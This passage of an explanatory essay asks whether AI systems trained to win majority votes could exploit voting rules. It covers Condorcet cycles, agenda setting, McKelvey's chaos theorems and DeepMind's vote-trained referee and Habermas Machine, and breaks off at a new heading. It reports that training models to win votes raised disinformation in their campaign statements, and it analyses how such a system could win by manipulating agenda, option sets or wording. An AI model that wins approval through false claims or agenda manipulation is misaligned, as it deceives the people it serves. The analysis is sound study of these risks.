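# Can a system trained to win majority votes exploit the voting rule?

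## What does it mean to train a system to win a majority vote, and what counts as exploiting the vote?

Majority voting settles a question by counting how many people favor each option. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into one decision, goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of choosing among several candidates. In the last few years, AI researchers have also used votes to train machine-learning systems. A vote-trained system drafts a policy, a proposal or an answer; people, or models that imitate people, vote on it; and the training procedure adjusts the system so that its next drafts win more votes.

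A system trained to win majority votes can win more of them by offering voters more of what they want. At least in principle, it can also win more by changing which options voters compare, the order in which they compare them, or how the options are worded. Political scientists have long studied this possibility in committees and legislatures. They call the list of options and the order of voting the agenda, and whoever decides it the agenda setter.

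### How votes become a training signal

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how likely it is to produce any given text. Training on votes means adjusting the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of text that won the vote.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simple version of this training. Their model read a real political candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, all played by one commercial language model with different personas, each picked one of the statements. El and Zou kept the statement most voters preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the other. They did this for 1,024 candidates and trained the model to make the kept text more likely. In a variant, they also trained the model to predict the voters'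 written comments, so that it learned something about why a statement had won.

The details of training differ when the output is a policy that a computer can simulate. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) estimated how a small change in each parameter would change the expected number of votes for the policy over a rival, then adjusted the parameters to raise that number.

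*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra stage that chatbot training usually includes. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores each answer by predicting how much people will like it. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behavior. In the most common form of reward model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean a 50% share for each answer, and a gap of one point means about 73% for the higher-scoring one. Before fitting the reward model, many developers reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a majority verdict, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous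 one.

In all of these loops, the voters choose between two options but have no say in which two they are given. El and Zou's model wrote both statements that its voters compared. Koster and colleagues chose the rival policy themselves. In chatbot training, developers have a model generate the candidate answers.

### Why majority rule looks like the natural target

The best-known argument for rewarding a system for winning majorities comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that when a group chooses between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The rule must give a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. It must ignore who cast which vote (anonymity).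 If all voters switch sides, the result must switch too (neutrality). And if an option is tied or ahead and some voters move toward it, that option must win (positive responsiveness).

The proof is short. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. Suppose the totals are equal, and let every voter switch sides. The totals are still equal, so the result has to stay the same; but neutrality requires it to flip, and a tie is the only result that survives flipping. Now let one person who had abstained vote for the first option. Positive responsiveness breaks the tie in its favor, and every further vote keeps it ahead. That is majority rule. (The argument needs voters who can abstain or be indifferent. May allowed for them, as Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out.)

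Each of the common alternatives violates one of the conditions. Weighting some people's votes more heavily breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the status quo, the option that stays in force if no proposal passes, breaks neutrality. A developer who does not want to decide whose taste counts more, or which policy deserves an advantage, therefore has a good reason to use majority rule. Koster and colleagues similarly recommend their method because it spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from choosing the objective.

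But the theorem applies to two options that have already been proposed. Neutrality guarantees that the count treats them alike, and it does not restrict the person or program that proposed them. Adding a third option makes the problem worse.

### Three voters, three options, no winner

Suppose that three people rank three policies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
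| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

In pairwise votes, each policy beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle. Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) compares such cycles to rock-paper-scissors. The comparison is apt because the best move depends entirely on what the other side has played.

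A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other available option in a two-way majority vote. There is none here. When one exists, it has a strong claim to be the group's choice, though it may not be anyone's favorite. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) gives an example with four options in which the Condorcet winner is every voter's second choice.

Miller also shows that a cycle can arise from ordinary disagreement over two separate issues. Suppose a town of three voters is deciding whether to build a library and a swimming pool. Voters 1 and 2 want the library, and voters 1 and 3 want the pool, so each project has majority support. But voter 2 dislikes the pool more than she wants the library, and voter 3 dislikes the library more than he wants the pool. Both would rather have neither project than both, so "build nothing" beats "build both" by two votes to one. "Build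 nothing" in turn loses to "pool only", which can lose to "library only", which loses to "build both". A system that drafts whole policy packages chooses among combinations like these.

Suppose voters choose among policies A, B and C in two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy in the second. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B. With the same ballots, any of the three policies can win, depending on the order of voting.

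### What counts as exploiting the vote

Adding a policy D that every voter ranks directly below C shows how bad the outcome can get. The ballots are now A, B, C, D for voter 1; B, C, D, A for voter 2; and C, D, A, B for voter 3. If the group starts with C and votes on one alternative at a time, B can replace C, A can replace B, and D can replace A, each by a fair two-to-one majority. The group then ends up with D, which every voter likes less than C. The example is Miller's, with different letters.

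It depends on sincere voting, which means voting at each step for whichever of the two options one prefers. Voters who know each other's preferences can do better by sophisticated voting, which takes into account how later votes will go. Before the vote between B and A, voter 1 can work out that A, his favorite, would go on to lose to D. So he votes for B, which beats D, and the group ends up with B. This avoids the unanimous mistake but not the cycle, because a majority still prefers A to B. In a single vote between two options, sincere and sophisticated voting are the same, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less.

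A vote-trained system exploits the vote when it wins with an outcome that a majority, or everyone, would reject in favor of another available option, or that the voters would reject if they knew the facts. An option is available if somebody could have put it to the vote, even if nobody did. Because the definition concerns only outcomes, it applies to a system with no intentions. Checking for exploitation requires holding further votes between the winner and each available alternative, and between the winner and its original rival once the voters have correct information.

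Under the majority part of the definition, a system clearly exploits the vote if a Condorcet winner exists and the system wins with something else. In a cycle, though, every option loses to some other, so any winner fails the check, even one that an honest chairperson chose by drawing lots. Failing the check then shows only that the majority vote did not by itself justify the outcome. To blame the system, one must also show that its choice of order, rival or wording changed the outcome. The unanimity part avoids this problem because any finite list of options includes at least one that the voters do not unanimously rank below another.

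Some bad results don't count as exploiting the vote. A policy may treat 40% of people terribly even if the other 60%, fully informed, prefer it to every alternative. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a majority over a minority in this way. This is an objection to majority rule, and it would apply equally to a system that didn't exploit the vote.

A system, or whoever runs it, might win in the exploitative sense in four ways. One is to hold a sequence of votes, as in the move from C to D. Another is to choose the single proposal that voters must take or leave. If D is the status quo, B would pass by two to one and C unanimously, so whoever picks the proposal can get either one passed, because a majority prefers each to D.

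When a system's reward is its average success across many comparisons, changing the set of options compared can also change the result. With only A, B and C, each option wins half of the votes cast in its comparisons. Adding D, which is nobody's first choice, raises C's share to two thirds and B's to five ninths but lowers A's to four ninths, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

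Finally, a system can win votes by changing its wording, including the factual claims it makes. El and Zou found that training models to win votes raised both their vote share and the rate of disinformation in their campaign statements. Voters might change their votes if they knew the facts. Whether they would is a separate question, and the votes won by false statements are harder to count than the statements themselves.

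### A vote maximizer and an agenda setter with a goal

Although a series of majority votes can lead to D, a system that only maximizes votes never gains by offering D instead of C, provided the voters see both policies as they are. Everyone ranks C above D, so anyone who prefers D to some rival also prefers C to that rival. C therefore gets at least as many votes as D against any opponent. The system will offer A against B, B against C, and C against A, though D might get as many votes as C against A. It will follow the opposition around the circle without settling on any policy.

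An agenda setter with a goal, by contrast, treats votes as a means. If its goal is D, it tries to win votes in whatever order leads to D, even if C would have been more popular. Political scientists make a similar distinction between human politicians. Strom (1990), for example, separates models of parties that seek votes, parties that seek policies, and parties that seek office.

The results known as the chaos theorems describe this agenda setter. The economist and political scientist Richard McKelvey proved the most famous of them. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) concludes that agendas can generally reach virtually any point in a space of policies, even one that everybody likes less than some alternative. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* explains that the theorem concerns where an agenda setter can lead a group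 of voters, not random outcomes, as the name has led readers to expect. The theorem establishes that a sequence of votes leading to an outcome exists, but someone who wants that outcome has to set the agenda, and the voters have to go along. Ali et al. (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, stress that McKelvey's setter faces voters who judge each proposal without thinking about what comes next.

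So the theorems would describe a vote maximizer only if it also had a goal other than votes and control over a series of votes. The training loops of El and Zou and of Koster and colleagues provide neither, since they reward the system for winning one comparison at a time. But a person could provide both. Someone who wants D, and who decides what comes to a vote and when, could use an ordinary vote maximizer to write the most persuasive case for B, then for A, then for D.

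## What happened when systems were trained to win people's votes?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained two systems on votes and then tested them on new voters. One distributed money among the players of an investment game. The other, the Habermas machine, wrote statements that a divided group might agree on. Both won more votes than the human-made alternatives. Whether either could have won by exploiting the vote depends on how much of the vote it controlled, and the first system controlled very little.

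### A game about sharing money

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a four-player game. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a referee then shares it out. One player, the head player, always receives an endowment of 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. A game lasts ten rounds, and players earn real money.

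If the referee splits the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets 0.4 coins back, and so does everyone else. The group as a whole gains 0.6 coins, but the contributor loses 0.6. Each player therefore does best by keeping all their coins and sharing in what the others contribute.

Koster and colleagues tested their system against three traditional sharing rules. To see how these rules differ, suppose that the endowments are [10,4,4,4], the head player contributes all 10 coins, and each tail player contributes 2. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6.

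| Rule | What a player's share depends on | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing (equal shares) | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 10.24 | 5.12 |

All three rules had problems when 756 people played under them. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but left the head player much richer than the rest. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other players were poorer. This may be because, as the table shows, the head player puts in 10 coins and gets back barely more than 10. A referee who wants votes has to please the three tail players without discouraging the head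 player, who can pay for most of the fund.

### Training a referee on simulated votes

Training required far more games than people could play, so the researchers built virtual players. These were small neural networks trained on roughly 4,000 records of human play to predict how many coins a person would contribute next.

The virtual players also voted. In pilot games, people's votes had depended most on their payouts relative to their endowments, so the researchers added up each virtual player's payouts over the ten rounds, divided by its endowment, and compared the totals under the two referees. If the first referee's total was higher by *d*, the player voted for that referee with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.4*d*)). An advantage of one round's endowment (*d* = 1) gave about an 80% chance.

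The virtual vote depended on nothing else, not even what the other players received. As a side effect, some votes were easier to win than others. At [10,2,2,2], an extra coin adds 0.5 to a tail player's total but only 0.1 to the head player's.

The referee was also a neural network. Each round it took in the four players' endowments, their contributions and the ratios between the two, and output each player's share of the fund. It had no memory of earlier rounds. Its reward was the expected number of votes, out of four, that it would win against one fixed rival, the liberal egalitarian rule. Because the reward counted votes, a fourth vote was worth as much as a third, whereas a referee rewarded only for winning a majority could have ignored the head player's vote.

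At each of 10,000 training steps, a program simulated 512 games under each referee, paired them up, and adjusted the network's parameters to raise the expected vote. Changing the sharing rule affects votes by changing what players receive for given contributions, which the program could calculate directly. It also affects votes by changing how much players contribute later. The program couldn't differentiate through contributions because they come in whole coins, so for this second effect it used a policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method that shifts the rule to make the contributions seen in games with above-average votes more likely.

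The researchers then tested the trained referee on people, used the new data to improve the virtual players, and trained again.

### How people voted

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the trained referee and ten under a rival, then voted on which of them to play with again. Besides the three traditional rules, there was a "rational" rival. The researchers had trained it in the same way, but with virtual players that adjusted their contributions to maximize their own earnings instead of imitating people. The supplement to Koster and colleagues' preprint breaks the votes down by endowment:

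| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10,2,2,2] | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| [10,4,4,4] | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| [10,6,6,6] | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| [10,8,8,8] | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| [10,10,10,10] | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |

Overall, the trained referee won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and 57% against the rational rule. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the published text gives 951 votes out of 1,744 (54.5%), but the counts by endowment add up to 951 out of 1,768 (53.8%). The second figure is probably right, because only the larger total fits the number of participants reported for the whole study, but the trained referee wins either way.

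The AI referee also won more votes than human referees. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players to act as referees, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In the only condition tested, [10,4,4,4], new players gave the AI referee 62.4% of their votes according to the published paper and 63.3% according to the preprint.

The trained referee was weakest in the [10,2,2,2] condition, where it got only 162 of 372 votes (43.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. The published text combines this condition with [10,4,4,4] and reports 47.4% for the two together, with no reliable difference, which makes the result look closer than it was in the most unequal condition. If all 372 votes were independent, 43.5% would be two and a half standard errors below an even split. But the four players in a group judge the same two games, and if they always voted alike,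 the gap would be only about one and a quarter standard errors. The loss therefore probably reflects a real preference for the liberal egalitarian rule, but it could be due to chance.

The virtual players had given the trained referee 51.3% of their votes in that condition. At equal endowments they gave it 51.9%, while people gave it 64.5%. The simulation was good enough to produce a referee that usually won, but it predicted the margin poorly and probably predicted the wrong winner at [10,2,2,2].

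People liked that the trained referee paid players roughly according to the fraction of their endowment they had contributed, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but punished free riding by giving almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When endowments were unequal, the rational rival tried the cruder strategy of paying mostly the three tail players, who have three of the four votes. The head player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less, so favoring the majority did not help the rival win votes.

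Under the test set out earlier, a winner must beat every available alternative in a vote. With all endowments pooled, the trained referee beat the other four rules, so it was the Condorcet winner among the five. But people vote within a group, and groups have different endowments. In a group with endowments [10,2,2,2], the trained referee would win a vote against strict egalitarian or libertarian sharing but probably lose one against liberal egalitarian sharing. Someone could therefore make it win there by choosing which alternative it faced.

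### What the referee could not control

The researchers chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the referee's training opponent after a simulated round robin among nine sharing rules. That rule won between 50.6% and 65.7% of the virtual votes against each of the other eight, and the researchers found no majority cycles. If the rules had formed a cycle, a referee trained to beat one of them might have lost to another, and the whole result would have depended on the choice of opponent. The trained referee also beat two traditional rules that it had not been trained against. Still, the nine rules all came from one simple family with two adjustable numbers, and a neural network can represent many sharing rules outside that family.

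A second restriction removed a large source of cycles. The network treated the four player positions alike, so if two players swapped endowments and contributions, they also swapped payouts. It could not learn a rule such as "never pay player 2". Suppose instead that a referee who can single out players has 12 coins to divide, and everyone votes for whichever division pays them more. Paying 4, 4, 4 and 0 beats equal shares of 3 by three votes to one. Paying 6, 5, 0 and 1 beats that, and 8, 0, 2 and 2 beats that in turn. Equal shares then beat 8, 0, 2 and 2, again by three to one, which completes the cycle. The network could still distinguish players by their endowments, as the rational rival did, but it could not form new majorities by giving different payouts to players with the same endowment and contribution.

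There was also only one vote, between two options, so the referee had no sequence to arrange. After voting, the group played four more rounds for money, and each referee's chance of running them equaled its share of the vote. Three votes out of four meant a 75% chance. This is the same as drawing one ballot at random and obeying it, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Each vote moved the odds by 25 percentage points, so voting for the less-liked referee could only hurt. Majority rule between two options gives no reason to vote strategically either, but under majority rule many votes make no difference to the outcome. The lottery gave everyone a reason to choose carefully. (A later review, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describes the voting rule as simple majority. The methods section of the original paper describes the lottery.)

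Finally, the referees could not talk to players, so they could not promise one thing and do another. Players knew the two referees as A and B, each with a color and a symbol, and judged them by ten rounds of actual payouts.

The study is good evidence that a system rewarded for votes can find a policy that people prefer to familiar alternatives, at least when they have tried both. It is almost no evidence about whether such a system would exploit a vote if it could, because Koster and colleagues had removed the means of doing so. They treat some of these restrictions as a safeguard, noting in the preprint's supplement that people keep control partly by choosing the competitors. That is reasonable, but it means the good result depends on the whole arrangement, and a developer who copies only the reward should not expect the same protection.

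### Letting the referee compete with itself

Some of the same researchers soon removed one of these restrictions. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a referee for the same game without choosing a rival for it. They started with a random referee and had people play two games under identical copies of it, without telling them the copies were identical. The games went differently because people behaved differently, and the players voted for the one they preferred. The researchers used these votes to train new virtual players, which then voted in simulated contests between the referee and a copy of itself. They repeated the cycle seven times with 1,656 participants in all.

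They also dropped the hand-built voting formula. The new virtual voters learned from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts, so their votes could depend on more than their own earnings.

The final referee won 54.3% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule and got at least half at every endowment level, including [10,2,2,2]. The overall result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). The vote share is close to the earlier referee's, which suggests that a carefully chosen opponent was unnecessary in this game.

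Majority cycles are a more obvious danger here, because a referee that keeps learning to beat its latest version could go around a cycle forever. To decide when to stop training, Balaguer and colleagues held simulated elections among the successive versions. Later versions consistently beat earlier ones until the gains stopped after the seventh round. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that this stopping rule assumes there are no majority cycles, and they recommend other training methods if cycles appear. Their elections support the assumption only for versions produced along one path of training, in a game where the referee still could not favor players by position.

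Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither the trained mechanisms nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand strategic behavior by voters. People who know a system will learn from their choices may play or vote differently to influence it. The researchers describe the field as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They also call training on votes "a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, and they suggest language models as a possible remedy.

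### The Habermas machine

DeepMind's best-known attempt at that remedy is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, with political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

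Each participant first writes a short opinion in private. A language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second model, called a personalized reward model, reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then rank a few of the resulting statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner. They write critiques of it, the machine produces revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

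The researchers trained both models on data from earlier groups, the reward model on people's rankings and the drafting model on statements that people had rated highly. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives 32 as an example of the number of drafts that enter the simulated election. It also reports that the election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

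The follow-up paper gives the Schulze method as an example of the voting rule. This method picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. If there is a cycle, it ranks chains of pairwise victories by the weakest victory in each. Suppose that seven people prefer A to B by 5–2, B to C by 5–2, and C to A by 4–3. The weakest victory in the chain from A through B to C has five votes. C's direct victory over A has only four, so A wins.

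The 2024 paper stresses another property of the rule, independence of clones, which means that near-copies of a statement do not split its vote. This matters when a language model writes the options, since it can easily produce ten versions of the same idea. In the earlier four-policy example, policy D was a clone of C, and adding it shifted the averages in C's favor. A clone-independent rule prevents that kind of shift, but it does not help when the language model never drafts a position.

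Using rankings also prevents participants from exaggerating how strongly they feel, though they can still misreport the order of their preferences. An earlier version of the system used scores for how much each person would like a statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that such scores may reward exaggeration.

### Did people prefer the machine's statements?

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time.

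Length explains some of the machine's advantage. Its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and length affected both the rankings and the ratings. People still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. But even in this careful experiment, the vote was affected by length, which has no bearing on the policy question. The mediators were also amateurs, so the comparison provides little evidence about professionals.

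The critiques made a larger difference. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To check that people weren't simply favoring the later statement or rewarding their own effort, the researchers had everyone write critiques but had the machine use them for only some of the statements. People ranked those statements higher. The critique stage gives participants some influence over which options they will vote on next, which voters in the investment game lacked.

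### What happened to minority views?

A system that seeks approval from a group of five could write for three of them and ignore the other two. Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine did this. They converted every opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, then placed each on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. They used these positions to estimate how much weight a statement gave to each side.

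Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, apparently because people in the minority used their critiques to object. The measure is rough, because a person's position on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how they rated their own agreement. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a machine that simply wrote for the majority.

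The participants' own opinions tended to move the other way, toward the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, and the minority side in 20% to 26%. Groups also became more united, and in one set the share of groups unanimously on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, agreement didn't change.

This change in opinion could reflect successful deliberation or pressure to conform. The researchers found no sign that groups shifted more toward the majority when more of the statements they read favored the majority view, which is evidence against the simplest explanation based on pressure. Still, a system that can change its voters' minds can win approval in a way that the investment referee could not. The Habermas machine's training rewarded endorsement of the statements, not changes of opinion, so any such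 effect was a by-product.

The machine has much more control over the vote than the referee does. It writes the options and selects which few of its drafts people will see. The protections are the simulated election, the critiques and the final vote by real people. But people vote only on the statements the machine returns, so their rankings can't show whether they would have preferred a discarded draft. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may endorse an inaccurate statement.

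### Later work and criticism

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) treat the voting rule as an adjustable part of the machine and suggest, for example, that a designer could choose a rule that amplifies minority voices. Choosing the rule also gives whoever runs the machine influence over the outcome before anyone writes an opinion. The adjustment would at least be visible, since anyone can inspect a voting rule. The language models are much harder to inspect, and the paper calls for tools that continually check whether the models represent participants faithfully.

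Critics have focused on the goal. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the values built into the machine's design and their implications for democracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews this debate and includes Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with what Habermas himself meant by deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement, even if they don't share every view in it. That is a fair reply as far as the statements go, but we can't tell from a high approval rating whether a statement records disagreement fairly or is just vague enough for everyone to accept, and the two cases would call for different decisions.

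*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion still takes human attention. If these representatives also voted, predicted preferences would replace real ones in the final decision as well as in training. The investment game gives a reason for caution, because its virtual voters probably picked the wrong winner in the most unequal groups.

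## How can an agenda setter lead a majority to almost any outcome?

Suppose three people share 100 coins. Voter 1 has 34, and voters 2 and 3 have 33 each. A chairperson proposes new divisions one at a time, and the group votes between each proposal and the division currently in force. A proposal may throw some coins away. Each person votes sincerely, for whichever of the two divisions gives them more coins.

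| Proposal | Votes for | Vote against |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | Voter 1 (34 → 50), voter 2 (33 → 50) | Voter 3 (33 → 0) |
| (60, 0, 10) | Voter 1 (50 → 60), voter 3 (0 → 10) | Voter 2 (50 → 0) |
| (0, 5, 20) | Voter 2 (0 → 5), voter 3 (10 → 20) | Voter 1 (60 → 0) |
| (10, 10, 10) | Voter 1 (0 → 10), voter 2 (5 → 10) | Voter 3 (20 → 10) |

Every proposal passes by two to one, yet each person ends up with 10 coins, less than a third of what they had, and the other 70 are gone. Each proposal takes a lot from one person and offers the other two a little more than they have. Whoever has just lost everything will then vote for a small gain. Voter 3 started with 33 coins, but once he has none, he votes for a proposal that gives him 10.

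If voter 1 is the chairperson, she can use the same method to take almost all the coins. She first proposes (50, 50, 0), which passes with her vote and voter 2's. Then she proposes (70, 0, 30), which passes with her vote and voter 3's. Finally she proposes (98, 1, 1), which passes because voter 2 prefers one coin to none. The original division would beat this final one by two votes to one. She could also have skipped a step, since (99, 0, 1) would have passed directly after (50, 50, 0).

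A larger group is no safer. Suppose 101 people have 100 coins each. The chairperson first proposes taking everything from 50 people and sharing it among the other 51, including herself, and wins by 51 to 50. She then proposes giving one coin to each of the 50 people who have nothing and keeping the rest. That also passes by 51 to 50, and she ends up with 10,050 of the 10,100 coins. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, note that no division of a cake among *m* people is stable, because *m* − 1 of them always prefer some other division. (Take a slice from anyone who has one and share it among everybody else.)

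### Policies as points

Political scientists extend the idea beyond money by describing a policy as a list of numbers, such as a school budget and a road budget. Each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each voter has an ideal point, the policy they like best. In the simplest version of the model, a voter prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point.

In one dimension, an agenda setter has little power. Suppose five voters have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 on a line, so the median voter is at 4. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that with an odd number of voters and preferences based on distance, the majority always agrees with the median voter. If the status quo is 7, a proposal can pass only if it is between 1 and 7. Each successful proposal is closer to 4 than the last, so no sequence of votes can move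 the outcome away from 4.

In two dimensions, different majorities can want changes in different directions. Each voter prefers the current policy to be replaced by any point closer to their ideal point, and these points fill a circle that is centered on the ideal point and runs through the current policy. With three voters, any proposal inside at least two circles wins. The set of points that beat a given point is its win set. It usually has several lobes, one for each majority that could form, so the setter can choose which majority to please.

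Median lines make it easy to find points in the win set. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and with an odd number of voters there is exactly one at right angles to any given direction. The reflection of the current policy across a median line is the point directly opposite it, at the same distance from the line. Every point strictly between the current policy and its reflection beats the current policy. The midpoint between the current policy and such a point falls short of the median line, so voters whose ideal points are on the line or beyond it are closer to the new point, and they are a majority.

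### When is there a stable point?

If a median line misses the current policy, the setter can use that line to find a winning proposal. A policy is therefore unbeatable only if every median line passes through it. Charles Plott worked out in 1967 what this requires of the voters, and McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) state his theorem exactly in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. Suppose there are finitely many voters, their preferences vary smoothly, and at most one of them has an ideal point at the policy. Then the policy is stable against small changes if and only if the remaining voters can be paired so that the members of each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. When preferences are based on distance, each pair's ideal points lie on opposite sides of the policy, on a straight line through it.

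Such a policy is stable because a proposal cannot be closer to both members of a pair, so it wins at most one vote from each pair. With five voters, one of them at the center, a proposal gets at most two votes. The central voter then plays the same role as the median voter on a line. A majority always prefers the policy closer to the center, so an agenda setter cannot lead the group outward.

But the symmetry has to be exact. Suppose one voter is at the center and the other four are one unit away to the north, east, south and west. If the northern voter shifts a tenth of a unit to the east, moving the policy a short distance from the center, east and very slightly south, brings it closer to the northern, eastern and southern voters. The move passes by three to two, so the center is no longer stable.

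A point can be stable without any pairing if two of five voters share it as their ideal point and the other three surround it, because a proposal to move away would need all three of their votes and no direction suits all of them. Four voters in a plane also always have a stable point, since a proposal needs three votes to pass. If their ideal points form a four-sided figure with no dents, the stable point is where the diagonals cross. Otherwise one voter lies inside the triangle formed by the others, and that voter's ideal point is stable. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) found that stable points almost never exist in two or more dimensions when the number of voters is odd, or in three or more when it is even.

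Even when a stable option exists, a group may never reach it. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) gives an example with four voters and five options. Four of the options form a cycle, each beating the next by three to one. The fifth is everyone's third choice and ties with each of the others. If replacing the status quo takes three votes, no option can replace the fifth, but the fifth cannot replace any other option either, so the group ends up with it only by starting there.

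### The chaos theorems

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal point in a space of at least two dimensions. He proved that if every policy can be beaten, a chain of proposals connects any policy to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it. The chain can end far from every voter's ideal point, and majority preferences never cycle only among a few moderate policies.

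It is a strong assumption that voters judge policies by distance. People dividing coins, for example, care about their own share, not about how far one division is from another. McKelvey's 1979 theorem requires only that each voter's preferences are continuous, meaning that small changes in policy make small differences to the voter, and that no two voters have the same preferences throughout any small region. Its conclusion is slightly weaker because it covers almost any two points rather than all of them. McKelvey proved it by showing that if the cycle covered only part of the space, voters' preferences would have to meet extremely restrictive conditions along the boundary of that part.

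Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem is often confused with McKelvey's, but it asks when a policy can move continuously through the space, with a majority favoring the movement at every moment. Schofield assumed smooth preferences. In a plane, these continuous paths stay more or less inside the Pareto set, the policies from which no change can help one voter without hurting another. As Miller explains, a majority that wants to move the policy toward a median line stops wanting to once the policy gets there, whereas McKelvey's proposals jump over the line.

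An agenda setter who can make only small changes may still have a lot of freedom if the policies have enough dimensions. Schofield (1983) found that, with an odd number of voters, a three-dimensional policy space splits into a finite number of regions, and a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other in the same region. With four or more dimensions, there is only one region. With an even number of voters, the same results require one more dimension.

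*The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari, 1997) reports that Jeffrey Banks found a subtle but critical error in McKelvey and Schofield's proofs about how many dimensions it takes to destroy stability. Saari derived the correct values for voting rules that require any given number of votes. The correction did not change the thresholds for simple majority rule, which are two dimensions for odd-sized groups and three for even-sized groups.

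Fiorina and Shepsle describe some political scientists who feared that these theorems made a science of politics impossible, and others who were already advising committee chairs on how to get their favorite policy. Fiorina and Shepsle also warned that instability is a property of models, and that researchers still had to show whether it describes real votes. The mathematics is not in doubt, but the theorems don't establish how often their assumptions hold or how long the chain of proposals has to be.

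### Building the path

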